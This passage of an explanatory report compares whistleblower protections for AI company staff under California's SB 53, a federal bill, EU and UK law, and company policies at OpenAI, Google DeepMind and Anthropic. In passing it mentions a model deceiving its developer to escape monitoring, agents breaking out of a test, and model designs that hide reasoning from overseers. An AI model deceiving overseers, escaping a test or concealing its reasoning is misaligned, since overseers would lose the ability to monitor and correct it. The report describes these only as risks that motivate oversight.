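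OpenAI says there are no settled standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. All three dismissed researchers see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all.

### Theft of model weights

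There is no well-known public case of an employee stealing model weights for reasons of conscience. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company may not notice a theft and has little incentive to announce one.

The best-known leaks of model weights were not clearly motivated by conscience. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them on the forum 4chan. The leaker is not known to have given a moral reason. In January 2024 a version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer.

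Justice Department prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The case does not involve model weights, and there is no known claim that he acted out of conscience.

Stealing weights would also have been a poor way to pursue most of the concerns raised at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner feared that foreign spies would obtain the weights, and a copy outside the company would have made that more likely. Balesni and Korbak wanted companies to avoid designs that people could not monitor, which they could argue for in a few pages. People who believe that no company should control a powerful model, or that outsiders must be able to test it without the company's permission, would probably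 be more tempted to steal the weights. A channel that led to independent testing might satisfy those who want outside tests, but those who oppose company control would want the weights to be public.

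## Laws and company policies for AI staff who report concerns

When OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers in October 2026, California already had a whistleblower law for AI companies, but it protects only some of their staff. A broader federal bill had stalled in the Senate. The European Union and Britain rely on general whistleblower laws that cover more kinds of workers.

| Law | Who may report | Subjects | Recipients | Remedy |
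|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes managing the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53's safety rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, unaddressed dangers, weak security | Regulators, police, Congress, supervisors | Labor Department complaint, then a jury trial |
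| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, the self-employed, staff of contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels and public authorities, or the public in limited cases | National courts, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and most other workers, including agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer and regulators, or the press in narrow cases | Compensation from an employment tribunal |

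### California's "covered employees"

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main protections are for a "covered employee", defined in the full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

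Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A researcher who tests for such behaviour is clearly covered, but an engineer who trains the same model and notices the deception may not be, because coverage depends on the employee's job, which the company describes, and not on what the employee knows.

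Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count. The employee may also report a breach of the developer's other duties under the law, even if the breach poses no danger.

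The list of internal recipients includes anyone with authority over the employee, and any other *covered* employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Many people would complain to a company lawyer or personnel manager, but one who has no responsibility for safety incidents does not clearly qualify.

Directive 19 left out intelligence contractors because they worked for private firms. SB 53 also appears to leave out contractors, along with many of the developer's own staff. But the excluded AI employees are better off than Snowden was, because SB 53 preserves their rights under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. An excluded engineer can use that section to report a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general. The section protects reports of broken laws, so it would not protect an engineer who reported a dangerous but legal release.

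California's legislature had passed a broader version in 2024, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047 defined employees more widely and set lower thresholds for what they could report.

### The anonymous process and the right to sue

California law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee each month on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises the law for requiring a secure channel and making companies tell staff about their rights.

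The monthly updates would have helped the complainant in the Gabbard case, whose lawyers learned of a second finding about eight months after the inspector general made it. But the developer still investigates itself, and SB 53 does not name an outsider to receive a report that accuses every director of approving an unsafe release.

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous process, but the ban on reprisal covers only employees with "reasonable cause" to believe that the information shows a danger or a breach. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry may therefore use the channel and still be unprotected if the company works out who sent the report.

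A covered employee who suffers reprisal can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove that it had independent grounds, which is the same pattern as in the Defense Department's rules under Directive 19. A judge can issue a temporary order before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff into silence.

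This burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mentions a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In a case like hers, a covered employee would first have to link the dismissal to a report that SB 53 protects, but would not have to disprove the company's reason.

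### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. Coons expressed concern that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. It would cover reports of AI-related violations of federal law, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about this kind of lapse.

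Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would only have to act in good faith, not prove that anyone broke the law. The bill is slightly stricter, since a person who turns out to be wrong must have *reasonably* believed that the conduct was a violation or a security lapse.

The danger standard is much wider than California's, because it has no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues apply it to the Hugging Face attack. An employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test could have warned the government without identifying a law that the company was breaking. Under SB 53, that employee would have needed to foresee a catastrophe or point to a breach of the developer's duties.

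An employee who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not made a final decision within 180 days, could take the case to a jury in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. These limits on contracts respond to an accusation by Senator Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that AI companies use severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage reports to the government. Unlike SB 53, the bill would not require companies to create an internal channel.

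Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to speed up the original bill through unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

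The same procedure had failed earlier that month for a bill that would require an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected to the requirement, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better first. The whistleblower bill has wider support, including a letter from 22 advocacy groups, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

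### European and British law

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act, and the protection took effect in August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker may also report directly to a public authority.

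The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. Workers can go public after an authority has failed to act in time, or immediately if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. This comes close to the last request in the "right to warn" letter, with the advantage that a court, not the company, decides whether the other channels failed. But the directive works through national laws and would probably give little help to someone employed in San Francisco.

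British law does not generally require private companies to provide an internal channel. It protects certain disclosures made anywhere inside the company, and sets stricter conditions for going to a regulator or the press. As IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show one of several specified failures. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health or safety. Health or safety dangers can arise from lawful acts, which gives British workers an advantage over those who can report only illegality.

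### A tester and a broken promise

Suppose a large AI developer hires a small firm to test its models. In its published safety framework, the developer promises not to release a model until outside testers have checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer then releases a model with the checks half finished. One of the firm's testers believes the developer has broken its promise, but knows of no law against releasing the model and has no evidence that the model is dangerous.

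In California, the tester would be wrong about the law, because SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to comply with the frameworks they publish or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Breaking the promise is therefore illegal, and a covered employee of the developer could report it without having to show any danger. The tester has the same evidence but works for someone else, so the developer could probably drop her from the project without violating the ban on retaliation. If her own firm dismissed her for telling the attorney general, she might have a claim against it under section 1102.5.

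She might also be mistaken about the promise. A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version, so the version on its website could be out of date. A covered employee who made that mistake would still be protected if she had reasonable cause for her belief.

The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so the tester's protection would depend largely on who paid her. If the developer paid her directly as an independent contractor, it would count as her employer and could not punish her for a protected report. If the testing firm paid her, the developer might be free to ask for her removal, unless she could show that the developer was acting through her firm. Sayidali and colleagues say that the defence bill amendment extends protection to contractors, but whether that would protect her from the developer depends on whom the amendment treats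 as the employer.

The subject of the tester's disclosure would be a further obstacle. A developer does not violate federal law merely by breaking its own framework, and violating a California statute does not count. The tester would need to reasonably believe that the developer was ignoring a substantial and specific danger. If the completed checks had shown the model giving useful advice on growing a pathogen, she would have a good case. If the developer had merely skipped the remaining checks, she might be able to show only that it had broken a promise.

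A tester in Paris could more easily show that the law covered her, since the EU directive includes contractors' staff. She would have to connect the promise to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An unfinished weapons check could be good evidence that the developer had not done so. In London, the Employment Rights Act can cover people supplied by one firm to work for another. A tester there could report a likely danger to health even if the release was legal, but unfinished checks alone might not show that harm was likely.

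A future federal law could also remove the duty that helps covered employees in California. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately promoted in 2026. The bill would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, overriding most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Even if SB 53's whistleblower provisions survived, staff could no longer report a company's failure to follow its safety framework as a breach of state law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

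### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain show how a company can discourage criticism that whistleblower law does not protect. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life.

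The same day, Andreas Kirsch published the non-disparagement clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had resigned earlier that month for a similar reason. He said the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He had raised the matter in September through a formal protected disclosure, but says nothing changed. Other staff then checked their own contracts and found the same clause, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it.

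Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any contract term to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure, so Google could not have used the clause to stop a researcher from properly reporting a crime. But Liguori and Kirsch objected to military work that may well be lawful. Their criticism was closer to policy disagreement, which British law usually does not protect, so the clause could most affect people whose objections are purely moral. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and thought it must be meant to intimidate people.

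On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer restricted criticism after employment ended. New hires still may not disparage the company while they work there, and existing contracts have not changed. IBTimes UK reports that employees want those contracts amended to give them legal certainty. An executive's assurance is less reliable for someone deciding whether to speak ten years from now, when the company may have different executives.

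Google said staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels, which would allow those leaders to reconsider a military contract. But Kirsch had already tried a formal disclosure about the clause, and Google announced its changes only after he and Liguori went public.

### The campaign to publish company policies

Worried employees can't trust an internal channel unless they know that it exists and how it works. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin organisation founded by Karl Koch, campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Koch argues that publishing them makes staff aware of internal options before they consider going to regulators or the media. He also wants companies to publish how many people use the channels and how their cases end, which he calls "Level 2 transparency".

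One unnamed company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had already published its policy in 2024, but Transformer criticised it for offering few specific guarantees and for sending complaints to the legal team, which would also defend the company against them. In late 2025 Anthropic was preparing to become the second major AI company to publish its policy. OpenAI later updated its own, and according to The Information, the two companies' example could pressure others to do the same.

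In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous AI capabilities, Anthropic had already promised staff protection from reprisal and an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework. Reports about the officer in charge of the framework could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, the opposite of Google DeepMind's approach.

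A company can change a voluntary policy or interpret it in its own favour. SB 53 may make some of these policies harder to ignore, because a large developer that includes a reporting process in its published framework would probably violate the law if it failed to operate that process. Only the attorney general could sue for the penalty, though, so an employee who relied on the policy would not receive the money.

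Published figures would help people judge whether a channel works. If a company received 50 safety reports in a year and changed something after 20 of them, staff would have a reason to think reporting was worthwhile. A total of zero would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the company had few problems or that nobody trusted the channel. From 2027, the California attorney general's office must publish anonymised information about the reports it reviews, but SB 53 does not require companies to publish figures on internal reports.

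### What Anthropic's staff may tell METR

In October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives its employees someone outside the company to talk to. Staff from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, would get "employee-like access" to Anthropic's hardware, offices, internal tools and systems. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories. One excluded category was "model architectures", the designs of its models, which the company considered especially likely to leak.

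Anthropic employees can therefore presume that talking to METR is allowed unless an exception applies, which reverses the usual presumption. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Apollo Research's assessors a list of approved staff. For example, an Anthropic employee who knew that a safety test had ended early could tell METR without first deciding whether the information was confidential, unless it fell into an excluded category.

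The exception for model designs would still have blocked part of the discussion that Mikita Balesni wanted at OpenAI. He was worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning, and an outsider may need technical details to judge how much they hide. Anthropic's concern about leaks is reasonable, because a rival could copy a design after one careless conversation. To reduce that risk without forbidding the subject, Anthropic could let one or two METR specialists examine designs on its premises and report only their conclusions.

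Anthropic's permission also does not provide legal protection. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists METR as a recipient of reports. If a manager punished an employee for an approved conversation, the employee could point to the company's instruction but would probably not have a reprisal claim under either text. The contract tester would have even less to rely on, because the instruction was addressed to employees and her own confidentiality agreement might still forbid the conversation. Legislators could close this gap by protecting reports to an evaluator that the developer has already given access to its systems.

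### Trade secrets and manageable dissent

The Information reported that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed bills to protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets might get out. However, Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. It had also eventually backed SB 1047, while criticising that bill's whistleblower provisions.

The worry about secrets is legitimate, because someone could steal a model's design from a government office that receives it, and courts cannot undo what a rival learns from the theft. SB 53 deals with this partly by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general must also strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government.

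Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A tester who believed that a company had broken its own promise but not the law could not safely rely on that immunity.

The companies have a better argument against the federal bill's list of recipients. The bill includes every member of Congress but provides no secure procedure for sensitive material. Congress could designate a few cleared staff to receive model designs and weights. It should not let the company control access to those staff, as Gabbard did with the complaint about her, and it would need to set a deadline for arranging a meeting with them.

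Companies also fear becoming unmanageable. Every release involves a judgement about risk, and an employee who is overruled could describe the decision as a failure to respond "appropriately" to a danger. The company would then struggle to dismiss that employee, even for poor work. It might also have to keep a person it no longer trusted in a job close to its model weights while a court considered the case.

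Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The standard does exclude vague unease about AI, but it has mostly been used in government, where civil servants usually have more protection against dismissal. Managers would notice the change more at a company that can normally dismiss staff at will.

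The concern about access is easier to address. SB 53 already allows a developer to discipline an employee for conduct unrelated to the alleged reprisal. A judge could also require the company to keep paying a suspended employee without restoring access to its most sensitive systems. This would protect the employee's income, but not their chance to keep influencing the company's decisions.

Wiblin thinks companies need more internal dissent because AI is developing too fast to rely on legislation alone. He argues that companies listen to their staff partly because they fear losing talented people who come to see them as the villains. That fear gives a sought-after researcher some protection that no statute provides, but an easily replaced contract tester has much less influence.
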